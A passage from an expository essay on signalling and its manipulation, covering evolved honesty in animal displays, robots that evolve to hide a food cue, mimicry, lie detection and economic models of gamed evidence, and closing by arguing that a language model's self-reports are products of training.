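In both simulations the sender also had no reason to mislead the receiver, whereas two dogs with one bone have opposed interests. Noble simulated such contests in *Tough guys don't dance* to see whether intention movements would become honest signals of strength. Two animals competed for a resource worth 100 units. Each knew its own strength and could see the other move towards attack or retreat. Reaching an attack took at least four steps, so each animal had time to read its opponent and withdraw. Noble compared these animals with others that could not see their opponent's movements and with others that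 could see its strength directly.

After thousands of generations, animals that could see strength directly seldom fought. Those that could see only movements fought until one overcame the other in about a quarter of contests, a rate not significantly different from that of animals that saw nothing. Strong animals nearly always began by advancing, but weak ones often did too, so an advance was poor evidence of strength. Strong and weak animals lost the same amount by advancing, no more than one unit per step until the advance became an attack. For threats between rivals to stay honest, something has to make threatening less worthwhile for weak animals than for strong ones.

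### How far selection exaggerates a cue

Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen (2018), in *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps*, show that the original cue can provide such a difference. Suppose male birds of higher quality fly best with longer tails. Each male has a natural optimum, the tail length that would be best for him if no female were watching. Females who want high-quality mates can use tail length as a cue, but once they do, a male gains by growing a longer tail than flight alone would favour.

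The model gives a male's fitness as

w = exp(λp) · exp(−½((a − n(q))/σ)²)

Here q is a male's true quality, p is the quality females take him to have, a is his tail length and n(q) is his natural optimum. λ measures how much female preference matters, and a larger σ means that departing from the optimum reduces fitness less. The natural optimum rises linearly with quality, with slope β. Biernaskie and colleagues set λ = σ = 1 to fix the scales, so seeming one unit better multiplies a male's fitness by about 2.7, and a tail one unit off the optimum multiplies it by about 0.61.

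Let A(q) be the tail length of males of quality q once neither sex can do better by changing, and let x = A(q) − n(q) be the exaggeration. If a male grows his tail slightly longer, females take him for a slightly better male. Each extra unit of tail raises his perceived quality by 1/A′, where A′ is the rate at which tails lengthen with quality. On the logarithmic scale, this is also what he gains in fitness. The cost is ½x², which rises by x for each extra unit of tail. He has no reason to change when gain and cost balance, so 1/A′ = x, or A′ = 1/x. Since A is the natural optimum plus the exaggeration, A′ is also equal to β + x′. Therefore

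x′ = 1/x − β

Females already recognise the worst male as the worst, so he gains nothing by exaggerating, and his exaggeration, x, is 0. Exaggeration rises steeply among males just above him, because the first small departure from the optimum barely reduces fitness, so slightly better males have to go further to stand out. It then levels off at x = 1/β. Exaggerating by x reduces a male's fitness to exp(−½x²) of what it would be if exaggeration did him no harm.

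| Slope β | Exaggeration one unit of quality above the worst male | Fitness left after the cost | Limit for the best males (1/β) | Fitness left at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 55% | 2 | 14% |
| 1 | 0.84 | 70% | 1 | 61% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 88% | 0.5 | 88% |

Weak cues thus become extravagant signals, while strong ones hardly change. A cue is weak in this sense if good and bad males differ little in tail length, even if tail length is a reliable guide to quality. The slope matters because it determines how much the first male to exaggerate gains while females still take tails at face value. One extra unit of tail makes him look two units better if the slope is 0.5, but only half a unit better if it is 2. He gains by lengthening his tail until the burden per extra unit of tail rises to 1/β, which is the limit in the table.

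Once males generally exaggerate their tails, females allow for it and are no longer deceived. But a male who went back to his natural optimum would now look worse than he is, so all but the worst have to keep exaggerating. Females are no better informed than when the tail was a cue, because in this model a natural tail already revealed a male's quality exactly. The information is therefore worth the same to them as before, and the exaggeration harms only males.

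The 14% in the table is an extreme case. With a slope of 0.5, a male gets within a tenth of the limit only if he is 5.6 units better than the worst male, and seeming that much better would multiply his fitness by about 270. As the slope approaches zero, the limit grows without bound, but with λ = σ = 1 a male who is u units above the worst never exaggerates by more than √(2u). This contradicts Biernaskie and colleagues' claim that exaggeration itself grows without bound at every quality above the minimum.

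Biernaskie and colleagues suggest that the model could explain why a peacock's tail is more exaggerated than a barn swallow's. The swallow's tail may have started out strongly related to quality, and the peacock's only weakly. Experiments on swallows fit this idea, since the tail length that is best for flight conveys nearly everything a female needs to know about a male. The explanation for the peacock is a guess, because nobody can measure its ancestor. A better test would be to estimate the slope in many living species and check whether those with shallower slopes have more exaggerated signals.

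### Why the signal stays honest

Suppose a male far above the worst grows the tail of a male one unit better than himself. He gains 1 on the logarithmic scale. But his tail was already 1/β beyond his own optimum and is now β further away, so he also loses an extra 1 + ½β², which leaves him worse off by ½β². With a slope of 2, bluffing leaves him with 14% of the fitness he would have had by being honest, compared with 61% for a slope of 1 and 88% for a slope of 0.5. These are the percentages from the last column of the table in reverse order. The stronger the original cue, the less fitness a male loses by signalling honestly and the greater the further loss if he bluffs.

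A long tail harms a poor male more than a good one because it is further from the poor male's optimum. Earlier models of the handicap principle usually had to assume that signals harm low-quality senders more. Here the difference follows from the slope of the original cue. If the slope were zero, all males would have the same optimum, and any given tail would harm them all equally. The harm from each male's tail would then have to cancel everything he gained from female preference. He would do equally well whichever male he imitated, so nothing would keep his signal honest.

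Honesty in the model therefore depends on the natural optimum continuing to rise with quality. Biernaskie and colleagues assume that this relationship doesn't change while the signal evolves. If a mutation allowed poor males to fly just as well with long tails, a long tail would no longer harm them more than it harms good males. They also assume that males differ only in quality, so all males gain equally from seeming one unit better and lose equally from a given departure from their optimum. If exaggerating harmed some males less than others of the same quality, a long tail could belong either to a good male or to one less harmed by exaggerating.

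The model assumes that females see tails perfectly and know how tail length relates to quality. Real females make mistakes, and Biernaskie and colleagues note that they may make more when the cue is weak. If so, females may never start choosing mates by a weak cue, and the extravagant signals that the model predicts for weak cues would less often begin to evolve. The model also describes only the state in which neither sex gains by changing, not the generations before it, when the first males to exaggerate may mislead females who still judge tails as if none were exaggerated.

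Bared teeth meet these conditions only in part. A dog needs its teeth to bite, and teeth of any other length would work less well, so the model predicts little exaggeration. Drawing back the lips takes almost no effort, and a frightened dog can do it as easily as one about to attack. The snarl is probably honest because the rival might attack in response. Oxford University Press classes threats of this kind as proximity signals, which work only if the sender comes close enough for the rival to attack, so a weak dog that bares its teeth at a strong one risks being bitten.

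## How a cue is hidden or faked when the sender loses

Ritualization requires a sender that gains from the receiver's response. A sender that loses from it can either hide the cue, as a mouse does by treading softly, or fake another one, as a harmless insect does by looking like a wasp. How well an owl can hunt by ear then depends on how much the mouse can quiet its steps.

### Robots that gave away their food

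Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, followed a cue from its first appearance until senders had mostly hidden it. They simulated small tracked robots in a square arena three metres across. Two objects that glowed red, one food and one poison, stood near opposite corners. A robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. It scored a point for every unit of time near the food and lost a point for every unit near the poison. Each robot could switch on a blue light without penalty, and its camera could detect the other robots' blue lights in every direction.

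Thirty-three genes determined how a robot's sensors controlled its movement and its light. In each generation, 1,000 robots foraged in 100 groups of ten. The best-scoring fifth became the parents of the next generation, with some recombination and mutation. The researchers sorted the offspring into groups at random, so a robot was no more closely related to its companions than to other robots and gained nothing by helping them. Helping could lower its own score, because only eight of the ten could feed at once and they sometimes pushed one another away. The researchers ran 20 separate lines for 500 generations each.

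In the first experiment, every robot's light flashed at random and was on half the time, and evolution could not change that. As robots evolved to find the food and stay there, their lights gathered around it. From the third generation on, blue light was significantly stronger near the food than in the rest of the arena. The light was purely a cue, and after generation 9 robots were significantly attracted to it.

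To measure how much the light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into four quarters, ranked them by the amount of blue light, and recorded how often the food lay in each. Their index of information is

I = (Hₘₐₓ − H) / Hₘₐₓ

Here H is the uncertainty about which quarter contains the food, calculated with Shannon's formula, and Hₘₐₓ is its value when all four quarters are equally likely. The index is 0 if the light gives no guidance and 1 if it always shows where the food is. For example, a robot would get an index of 0.12 if the food lay in the brightest quarter 52% of the time, rather than the 25% expected by chance, and in each of the other three 16% of the time.

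In the second experiment, the use of the light could evolve too. The robots again started by lighting up at random, and the index rose to a peak of 0.12 in generation 16. By then the light was drawing competitors to the food, and robots that stayed dark there did better. The index fell steeply until generation 46. From generation 53 on, robots were much less likely to light up near the food than near the poison. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of the robots never lit up near the food.

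But the index never fell to zero, and robots were still attracted to blue light, on average, at the end. On a scale from −1 for robots that always moved away to 1 for robots that always approached, their attraction averaged 0.06 after generation 36, compared with about 0.2 in the first experiment. About a third of the final robots tended to avoid blue light, while another third were attracted more than twice as strongly as the average. Most robots stayed dark at the food, but 11.2% had their lights on there more than half the time.

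### Why the robots stopped short

A robot that lights up at the food loses only if other robots come. While the light was a good guide to food, it attracted them, and selection strongly favoured staying dark. As more robots went dark, following the light became less useful and attraction to it weakened. The robots that still lit up then drew fewer competitors and lost less, so selection against them weakened. Mutation kept producing new robots that lit up at the food, and eventually it added them about as fast as selection removed them.

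The timing fits this explanation, because attraction to blue light started to fall about 20 generations after the information started to fall. Mitri and colleagues also found that selection against lighting up at the food was stronger when robots responded more to light. But that correlation averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 lines, so the evidence for this step is modest.

Robots that light up at the food can remain more common if selection against them weakens as they become rarer, as a rough calculation shows. Let p be their share of the population, μ the share that mutation adds each generation, and s the fraction of them that selection removes each generation. Then p settles where sp = μ. With μ = 0.001 and a constant s of 0.1, p settles at 1%. If instead s = 0.1p, then 0.1p² = 0.001 and p settles at 10%.

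If mutation maintains the leftover light, reducing mutation should reduce the light. Mitri and colleagues tested this by cutting the rates of mutation and recombination to a hundredth from generation 250 onwards. Over the last ten generations, these robots lit up near the food 8% of the time, compared with 12% at the usual rates. The fall is in the expected direction but small, whereas in the rough calculation a hundredfold cut in mutation eventually lowers p tenfold, even with fading selection. Weak selection acts slowly, though, so 250 generations may not have been enough.

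Even so, neither the information in the light nor the robots' attraction to it fell significantly. With fewer harmful mutations, the robots foraged better and crowded more densely around the food, so although each robot lit up less often, more of them were there. A robot could switch off its own light, but it could not control how many others were shining beside it, and it could not feed without adding to the crowd.

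Mitri and colleagues think the same process should be common in nature, and that it may explain why animals with conflicting interests vary so much in how they communicate. Weak selection allows many variants to survive. They mention moths, whose camouflage varies greatly within a species, which biologists have long struggled to explain.

### Prey that learned to look poisonous

A sender can hide a cue, which removes information, or fake it, which supplies false information. Lehmann, Goldman and colleagues (2014) studied faking in *From Cues to Signals* using digital organisms, short computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete for resources. Half of the prey born in each population were poisonous and a quarter were safe to eat. The remaining quarter were also safe, but they could evolve an instruction that changed which kind of prey they appeared to be. Poisonous prey could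 not change their appearance, so their appearance was at first only a cue.

A predator that ate safe prey gained a quarter of the food the prey had collected. One that ate poisonous prey lost between 1% and 100% of its own store, depending on the strength of the poison. Predators at first attacked anything in front of them, but mutations could restrict their attacks to prey with a particular appearance. The researchers evolved 30 populations at each strength of poison for about 4,200 generations.

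When the poison was weak, most populations of predators never learned to tell poisonous prey from safe prey. When it took more than about 20% of a predator's store, they nearly always evolved to avoid poisonous prey, and at 40% or more every population did. Where predators ate everything, mimics altered their appearance but showed no clear preference for looking poisonous. When the poison took 30% or 40%, mimics clearly preferred to look poisonous, and they survived better than the safe prey that could not disguise themselves.

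The predators went on avoiding prey that looked poisonous, although some of it was now good to eat. In the earlier example of the two rivals, free faking continued until footfalls were worth nothing, but here the researchers had limited the number of possible mimics. Going by births alone, if every possible mimic looked poisonous, two out of three poisonous-looking prey would still be poisonous. A predator that gains G from eating a mimic and loses L from eating a poisonous prey should then avoid all poisonous-looking prey if L is more than half of G. Without mimics, it should avoid them however small the loss. This agrees with a further test by Lehmann and colleagues, in which predators evolved to avoid weaker poisons when the researchers prevented mimicry.

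This result depends heavily on the fixed birth ratio. No such rule stops mimics from outnumbering a real poisonous species, and if they did outnumber it, predators might do better to ignore its appearance.

Even among the prey that could disguise themselves, looking poisonous never became universal. Lehmann and colleagues think this is because a poisonous species can protect only a limited number of mimics. As mimics become more common, predators gain more by attacking poisonous-looking prey, so the disguise offers less protection. Faking can therefore limit itself much as hiding does, because when receivers respond less to a cue, a sender gains less from faking it and loses less by failing to hide it.

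Even a poor disguise could be worth having. In another set of runs, predators saw through the disguise 90% of the time. When the poison was strong, the number of mimics that looked poisonous was still 29% to 41% of the number in runs where the disguise always worked. Even a poor imitation gives some protection against a predator that could lose much of its store by a mistake, so faking can begin long before it is convincing.

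### Signs of lying

A liar also loses if the listener notices the lie, but people can learn to control what they reveal within their lifetime, without natural selection. Liars know what listeners look for because beliefs about lying are widely shared. According to *I Told You So!*, people across the world, including police officers and teachers, believe that liars avoid eye contact, shift their posture, touch their face or body and seem nervous.

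The best-known survey of the evidence, a 2003 meta-analysis by the psychologist Bella DePaulo and colleagues, covered 158 possible cues to lying. Nearly three-quarters had no reliable connection with lying, and the median effect was d = 0.10. To calculate d, the difference in a cue between the average lie and the average truth is divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the cue varies among statements of the same kind. Suppose a listener hears one lie and one truth, and guesses that the statement showing more of the cue is the lie. If the cue follows a bell curve of the same width for lies and truths, an effect of 0.10 makes the listener right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

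A few cues do slightly better. *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* describes a later meta-analysis by Sporer and Schwandt, who pooled 41 studies of nine features of speech. Only two were reliably associated with lying. Liars spoke at a higher pitch (d = 0.268) and took longer to answer (d = 0.177). By the same calculation, a listener who judged by pitch would be right about 58% of the time, and one who judged by delay about 55%. Speech errors, pauses and repetitions did not reliably indicate lying.

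People distinguish lies from truths about 54% of the time. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) gives two possible explanations, that listeners rely on the wrong cues and that few right ones exist. Both seem to contribute. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* cites an estimate that even the best combination of cues would give no more than 70% accuracy. If half of all statements are lies, guessing gives 50%, so listeners gain about 4 of the 20 percentage points that the cues could add. The other 30 points are out of reach even for a listener who uses the cues perfectly.

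Even these weak effects may be exaggerated. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to argue that many estimates are too high, because researchers tend to publish striking results and many of their studies are too small to measure weak effects well. If people could not use such cues at all, slight publication bias would still be enough to produce a similar published record. The researcher Leanne ten Brinke writes in UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* that a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language had together predicted truthfulness with 90% accuracy. These findings did not carry over when she tried to use them to spot deceptive appeals in new cases. Much of a rule's accuracy on one set of cases may come from chance features of that set.

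Small effects could mean that liars hide the signs of lying, or that lying never produced strong signs. An experiment at the University of Edinburgh gives more direct evidence of hiding. Speakers in a game could lie whenever they liked, and researchers checked more than 1,100 of their utterances for 19 possible cues, including pauses, changes in speech rate and shifts of gaze. Listeners reacted to the familiar signs of lying within a few hundred milliseconds, but speakers showed those signs more often when they were telling the truth. The most likely reason is that liars suppressed them, while truthful speakers had no need to. If so, listeners who trusted the signs were relying on a cue that liars had learned to hide.

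What liars say may be harder to control than how they behave. *I Told You So!* reports moderate effects for verbal cues. Liars tend to give fewer details and contradict themselves more. *Indirect and Unconscious Deception Detection* argues that pessimists have mostly reanalysed old data. All but four of the studies in the 2003 meta-analysis date from 1970 to 1997, when researchers concentrated on non-verbal behaviour and often asked people to lie about their feelings. Later work has looked more at accounts of events. A liar can sit still and hold a listener's gaze, but to match the detail of a true account he has to invent facts, any of which the listener could check or he could later contradict.

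### What limits concealment

Some cues come from an activity that the sender cannot give up. Mitri and colleagues give the example of a small rodent on the forest floor at night, which has to move to eat and can't move without brushing against something. But selection can change the way it moves, or make it avoid the noisiest ground. Mitri and colleagues expect selection to act on all cues to some degree, but they expect anatomy, physiology and behaviour to limit it more in some cases than in others.

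A mouse may stop benefiting from moving more quietly long before it is nearly silent, because it finds less food. Suppose a mouse that moved in the way best for foraging would make 10 units of noise, and that moving x units more quietly reduces its fitness by ½x² through lost food. If each unit of noise it avoids adds 2 units of fitness by making owls less likely to catch it, it does best to stop at x = 2, with 8 units of noise left. The first small reduction in noise lowers its fitness from foraging very little, so some quietening is worthwhile whenever owls are listening. Each further reduction lowers that fitness by more than the last, so the danger from owls would have to be five times as great to make silence worthwhile.

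Hiding a cue from one receiver can also hide a signal from another. Male field crickets on the Hawaiian island of Kauai sing to attract females, but a parasitic fly also follows the song, and its larvae kill the singer. The song is a signal to females and a cue to the fly. Zuk, Rotenberry and Tinghitella reported in *Silent night* (2006) that altered wings that cannot produce the song had spread to more than 90% of males there in fewer than 20 generations. A silent male is safer from the fly but harder for a female to find. Silent males seem to compensate by staying near the few that still sing and meeting the females that the song attracts. This works only while some males sing, so a male benefits less from being silent as more males become silent.

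Selection against a cue also depends on how much receivers need it. The simulated robots could largely do without blue light, since the two red lights narrowed their search to two places. When the blue light became less informative, they lost little by relying on it less, and the pressure to hide it eased. An owl hunting in complete darkness may have only sound to guide it. It would keep striking at faint rustles, and mice would remain under pressure to move more quietly, until the food they lost by doing so outweighed the added safety.

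## How far to rely on evidence the sender can alter

A search engine chooses how much its rankings depend on the text of a web page, and site owners then adapt their text to that rule. By relying less on the text, the search engine can give them less reason to alter it. Owls, by contrast, cannot agree among themselves to respond less to rustles so that mice will have less reason to tread softly. Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, conclude that a receiver in the search engine's position should put less weight on evidence that senders can alter than the evidence seems to deserve, even after the receiver has allowed for the alterations.

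### A search engine and the sites it ranks

Each sender in the model has a natural action, η, which is what it would do if nothing depended on it. It also has a gaming ability, γ, which is how readily it changes what it does once something depends on it. For a website, η could be how relevant the site really is to a search, and γ the owner's skill at search engine optimisation or willingness to pay for it. The receiver sees neither. It sees a single number,

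x = η + mβγ

where β is the weight the receiver puts on x, and m is how easy this kind of evidence is to manipulate. The receiver then gives the site a rating, y = βx + β₀, where β₀ is a constant. It wants the rating to match the site's relevance, and its loss is the average of (y − η)².

The formula for x follows if a site gains in proportion to its rating and loses (x − η)²/(2mγ) by inflating x. One more unit of x raises the rating by β and the loss by (x − η)/(mγ). The site stops inflating x when these increases are equal, which happens when x − η = mβγ.

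A pure cue, which is rare in practice, is the case m = 0. No sender can inflate x, so x equals η however the receiver uses it, and the receiver should take x at face value.

Now let m = 1, and let η and γ each have a variance of 1 and be unrelated to each other. The constant β₀ takes care of the averages, so only differences between sites matter. Measured from the averages, the error in a site's rating is β²γ − (1 − β)η, which makes the loss

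L = (1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term grows when the search engine gives too little weight to real differences in relevance, and the second when it rewards gaming.

A search engine that ignores x gives every site the same rating and has a loss of 1. Sites then have no reason to inflate x, so x matches their relevance exactly. An engineer who studied the data then would recommend taking x at face value, with β = 1. But once the search engine does so, sites start inflating x, and the loss is 1 again, the same as when the search engine ignored x.

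The economist Charles Goodhart warned in 1975 that a statistical regularity is likely to collapse when someone starts using it to control what people do. Frankel and Kartik treat the better-known version of Goodhart's law, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, as a later rephrasing. In the example, the regularity weakens but doesn't collapse. At β = 1, half of the variance in x still comes from relevance. If sites kept behaving as they do at β = 1, the search engine could halve its loss by halving the weight, so half of the loss comes from the gaming and half from reading x as if nobody were gaming.

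But sites game less when the weight is 0.5, so x becomes more informative and a fresh estimate gives a weight of 0.8. The next estimates are about 0.61 and 0.73, and the swings get smaller until the weight settles at 0.68, where the loss is 0.318. Frankel and Kartik call this a fixed point because data produced under that weight lead to the same estimate.

The search engine can still do better by setting the weight to 0.59, which gives the smallest loss, 0.289. The table splits each loss into the part that remains even when the receiver makes the best use of the data, and the part that comes from weighting the data too heavily or too lightly.

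| Rule | Weight β | Loss from muddled data | Loss from misusing the data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Re-estimate until nothing changes | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Take x at face value | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

At the fixed point the search engine already makes the best use of its data, so changing the weight slightly adds almost no loss from misuse. But lowering the weight also reduces gaming, which muddles the data. Lowering it by 0.01 reduces the loss from muddled data by about 0.006 and adds less than 0.001 from misuse. Each further cut of that size has roughly the same benefit but does more harm than the last, until the harm of a further cut equals its benefit at a weight of 0.59.

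Committing to this weight reduces the loss by only about 9% compared with the fixed point. Frankel and Kartik show that the gain can be far larger when the worst senders game the most, as when sellers of shoddy products buy the most fake reviews. For some parameter values, the fixed point is then almost as bad as ignoring the data, while the best rule is almost perfect. When relevance and gaming ability are unrelated, the correction is more modest, and the best weight is at least about 79% of the weight at the fixed point, however manipulable the data.

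### Why the receiver must resist better data

Once the search engine has lowered its weight on x to 0.59, sites game less and x becomes a better guide to relevance. An analyst who examined the new data would find that the best weight is now 0.74. Switching to it would reduce the loss from 0.289 to 0.258 if sites kept behaving as they do at 0.59. But x is this good a guide only because the search engine relies on it so little. Once sites adapted to the new weight, the loss would be about 0.370, worse than at either 0.59 or the fixed point.

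Good's theorem does not apply here, because the senders react to how the receiver uses the information. The search engine would gain from promising to hold back, as would the neighbour that weak territory owners kept out. But the promise will not help if the search engine breaks it whenever the data improve.

Frankel and Kartik think such a commitment makes most sense for a receiver with market power, such as Google, Amazon or a government deciding who is eligible for a benefit. Senders adapt to that receiver's rule, so it benefits from weakening their incentives. It must still keep the commitment, and a simple rule may help. In slides for *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2020) grant that more complicated rules can usually do better than a linear one, but a linear rule is easier to verify and to commit to.

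A small bank among many has no such reason to put less weight on credit scores. If it did so alone, borrowers would go on managing their scores for all the other banks, and it would make worse loans than its competitors. The same goes for a college that relies less on admission tests than its rivals. A competitive market should therefore settle at the fixed point. Getting to the more accurate rule would take regulation or collusion.

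Another way to commit is to let someone else process the evidence first. *Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball 2019) studies an intermediary that combines several features of a sender into one score. As Frankel and Kartik describe it, the intermediary wants the receiver's decision to be accurate and can commit to a formula, but it can't control how the receiver uses the score. If the score used only one feature, reducing that feature's weight would achieve nothing, because a receiver such as a bank could scale the score back up. With several features, the bank sees only their combination, so it can't restore the weight that the formula took from the most manipulable one.

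Blurring the evidence is less promising, at least in the search engine's case. Suppose it could see x only with random noise of variance 0.2 added. After re-estimating, it would settle on a weight of about 0.63, and sites would game less than before. But its loss would rise from 0.318 to about 0.37, because the noise removes more information than the reduction in gaming restores. Whether a receiver gains by limiting its evidence depends heavily on which observations it gives up. *Bayesian Elicitation* (2019) finds that in a large class of games where the receiver chooses between two actions, a receiver that can limit what it observes does as well as one that can commit to its actions. The ability to limit its observations also ensures that the receiver benefits from acquiring information beforehand, which could otherwise leave it worse off.

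### Two explanations for a high number

Evidence can remain informative even when senders game it. In Biernaskie and colleagues' model, females can still judge males by their exaggerated tails, because males differ only in quality. The same would be true for the search engine if all sites had the same gaming ability, because every x would be too high by the same amount, which it could subtract.

Differences in gaming ability cause the trouble. At a weight of 0.5, a site with a relevance of 1 and a gaming ability of 1 shows x = 1.5, and so does a site with a relevance of 0.5 and a gaming ability of 2. If nothing depended on x, the first would show 1 and the second 0.5. Once both show the same number, re-estimation cannot separate them.

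*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard example of a signal that stays informative because senders differ in only one way. Some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. The employer can't tell them apart when hiring but can see their education. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker who got 1.5 units would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he takes the wage of 1 instead. A more productive worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he gets the education. The employer's experience with the people it hires then confirms its initial belief that the more educated workers are more productive. Spence defines an equilibrium as a set of beliefs that confirm themselves in this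 way.

Education reveals productivity perfectly here without raising it, but signalling can leave all the workers worse off. If half of them were of each kind and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone 1.5. With signalling, the less productive workers get 1 and the more productive ones are left with 1.25.

Spence's result depends on education being harder for the less productive workers. Suppose that some of them found studying as easy as the more productive workers do, perhaps because their parents paid for tutors. They too would study and end up with 1.25. A degree would then no longer distinguish them from the more productive workers, and an employer who paid every graduate 2 would lose money on some of them.

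What a sender does reflects both their natural action, meaning what they would do if no one were judging them, and their ability to game the evidence. Frankel and Kartik (2019) show in *Muddled Information* that when senders have more to gain, or can manipulate the evidence more easily, their behavior reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions. Showing the same evidence to more receivers can therefore leave the existing ones worse informed, because senders then have more to gain from manipulating it.

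Suppose one lender in the earlier example uses a credit score, with m = 1, and has settled at the fixed point with a loss of 0.318. A second lender then starts to use the same score, and borrowers care equally about both lenders. Each extra point now helps a borrower with both lenders, so for any given weight borrowers inflate their scores twice as much. Each lender settles on a weight of 0.5 and has a loss of 0.5. The second lender is better off, since its loss without the score would have been 1. The first lender relies on the score less than before, but its loss has risen by more than half.

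### When gaming ability is worth knowing

Frankel and Kartik's advice assumes that the receiver cares about the natural action and not about gaming ability. That seems right for a search engine but less so for a university, because a student who can work hard for an admission exam may also be able to work hard for a degree.

Reyes, Riehl and Xu (2024), in *Stakes and Signals*, tested this in Brazil. The country's national school-leaving exam, the ENEM, originally measured the quality of high schools, so individual students had little to gain from a good score. In 2009 the federal universities, which are free and highly selective, began using the exam to admit students, but they adopted it in different years. Most Brazilians study near home, so the exam decided whether some students could get into the best universities in their state, while it decided very little for similar students elsewhere.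 Reyes and colleagues compared how results changed across states as universities adopted the exam, among final-year students who would probably have taken it anyway.

Higher stakes widened the gap in average scores between private and public schools by roughly 10%. Scores rose most at private schools that organise their teaching around exam preparation, so richer students seem to have been better at gaming the exam. But the scores also became better predictors of success at university. Their correlations with staying enrolled and graduating rose by about 10% to 30%, depending on the measure. The improvement also appeared among students on the same degree courses, so it was not merely due to high scorers getting into better courses. It is unclear whether the scores also became better predictors of earnings, because the wage data came from too early in the students' careers.

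Private-school students improved on a wide range of skills, including many that matter for a degree, so preparing for this exam probably taught them something useful. A low-stakes exam may also have been a poor measure to begin with, since it partly measures who tries. Either way, the result contradicts the common assumption that preparation only adds noise to exam scores. The result doesn't make the exam fairer, and Reyes and colleagues conclude that universities face a trade-off between equality and accuracy.

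Frankel and Kartik's model can be extended to this case. Suppose the receiver wants its rating to match a mixture of the two traits, with a share κ for gaming ability and 1 − κ for the natural action. If the traits are unrelated and m = 1, the receiver should put less weight on x than at the fixed point when κ is below about 0.38, and more when κ is above it. At the threshold, x mixes the traits in exactly the proportions the receiver wants, and the loss is zero with the averages and variances of the search engine example. An admissions office would therefore need to know what preparing for its exam involves before deciding to discount the scores.

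The receiver may also care about how much effort senders put into gaming the evidence. A government that doesn't want citizens to waste time qualifying for a benefit should give the evidence even less weight than accuracy alone requires. A firm that profits from the work its employees do to impress it may want to give the evidence more weight.

### Indices and their manipulation

Instead of discounting evidence, a receiver can look for evidence that senders can't alter. Spence called attributes that people can't alter "indices" and those they can alter "signals". Education is a signal. Age is an index because, although it changes, nobody can choose to change it. Spence's distinction concerns only the sender's control over a trait, whereas biologists distinguish signals from cues mainly by why the trait exists. A mouse's rustle is a cue to a biologist, but it would be a signal in Spence's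 terms because the mouse can make less noise.

An index corresponds to m = 0 in Frankel and Kartik's model. In the model, x is so useful because it is both unalterable and equal to what the receiver wants to know, but an index is only guaranteed to be unalterable. A job applicant's age, for example, is equally hard to fake but may reveal very little about how well he would do the job.

Spence took the two terms from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who used them in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970) to analyse how states judge one another's intentions. According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis contrasted signals, which states can send "on the cheap", with indices, which are too costly or too much a part of the state to fake. A promise not to attack is a signal, since a government planning an attack can make the same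 promise. The size of a state's army is closer to an index.

Jervis also examined how states manipulate indices, which makes the division between indices and signals less clear. A state has a reason to manipulate an index once it knows that others use it. Suppose a government judges whether its neighbour is preparing for war by counting the trains that run to the border. As long as the neighbour is unaware of this, it runs as many trains as its army needs, and the count is a good guide. If the neighbour finds out, the trains cost as much as before, but it now has a reason to send empty ones to look threatening, or to move its troops by road to look peaceful.

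The sociologist Erving Goffman, whose work Jervis drew on, made a similar distinction in everyday life between the expressions a person gives and those he gives off. He gives expressions by deliberately using words and other symbols for their agreed meanings. The expressions he gives off include everything else from which others draw conclusions about him, much of it perhaps unconscious. For example, a dinner guest may praise the soup but give off a different impression by leaving most of it. Cartmill (2023), in *Using the Senses in Animal Communication*, compares Goffman's distinction with the one biologists make between signals and cues.

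People attend to expressions given off for the same reason that states attend to indices, and in both cases the sender may be able to alter the evidence. A guest who suspects that his host is watching his bowl can finish soup he dislikes. Cartmill notes that a pigeon's limp is a cue to its poor health, but that some other birds have evolved a display in which they pretend to have a broken wing to lead predators away from their nests. The display works because predators benefit from chasing birds that really are injured. Cartmill adds that people can fake almost anything in language, so they have to rely on social norms, the strength of their relationships and the damage that lying does to a reputation.

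Traits therefore differ in how hard they are to alter, and that difficulty can change. Frankel and Kartik suggest that a receiver with several kinds of evidence should cut its weight most on those that senders can manipulate most easily. Credit scores, for instance, should depend relatively more on how long someone has had credit and less on how much of it they are using now, if the length of the history is harder to manipulate. Their model treats m as fixed, but Jervis's point suggests that it may not be. If lenders moved most of their weight to the length of a credit history, borrowers would have a reason to open accounts years before they needed them.

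## Why a model's statements about itself are shaped outputs

A language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. When a user asks whether it is anxious, sure of a fact or pursuing a hidden goal, its answer is a self-report, produced by the same process as everything else it writes. The developer only has to train the model to say something else to change what it says about itself. Footfalls and credit scores are harder to shape, because a weak animal needs some weight to fake heavy footfalls and a borrower who wants a better score has to change how he borrows.

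Developers shape that process in two stages. In pretraining, they adjust the network's internal settings until its predictions match an enormous body of human text. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) points out that people describe their own experience in much of this text, including diaries, fiction, interviews and clinical descriptions. A model that predicts such text well can write a fluent account of sadness before anyone has asked it about itself. In post-training, developers reward some answers over others, such as those that are correct or that people prefer, and the network shifts towards giving similar answers.

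A self-report can be true and still come from training alone. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard design for language models, because its developer trained it to say so. The model need not have examined its own design, and different training could have produced a different answer.

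### Sender, receiver and selection

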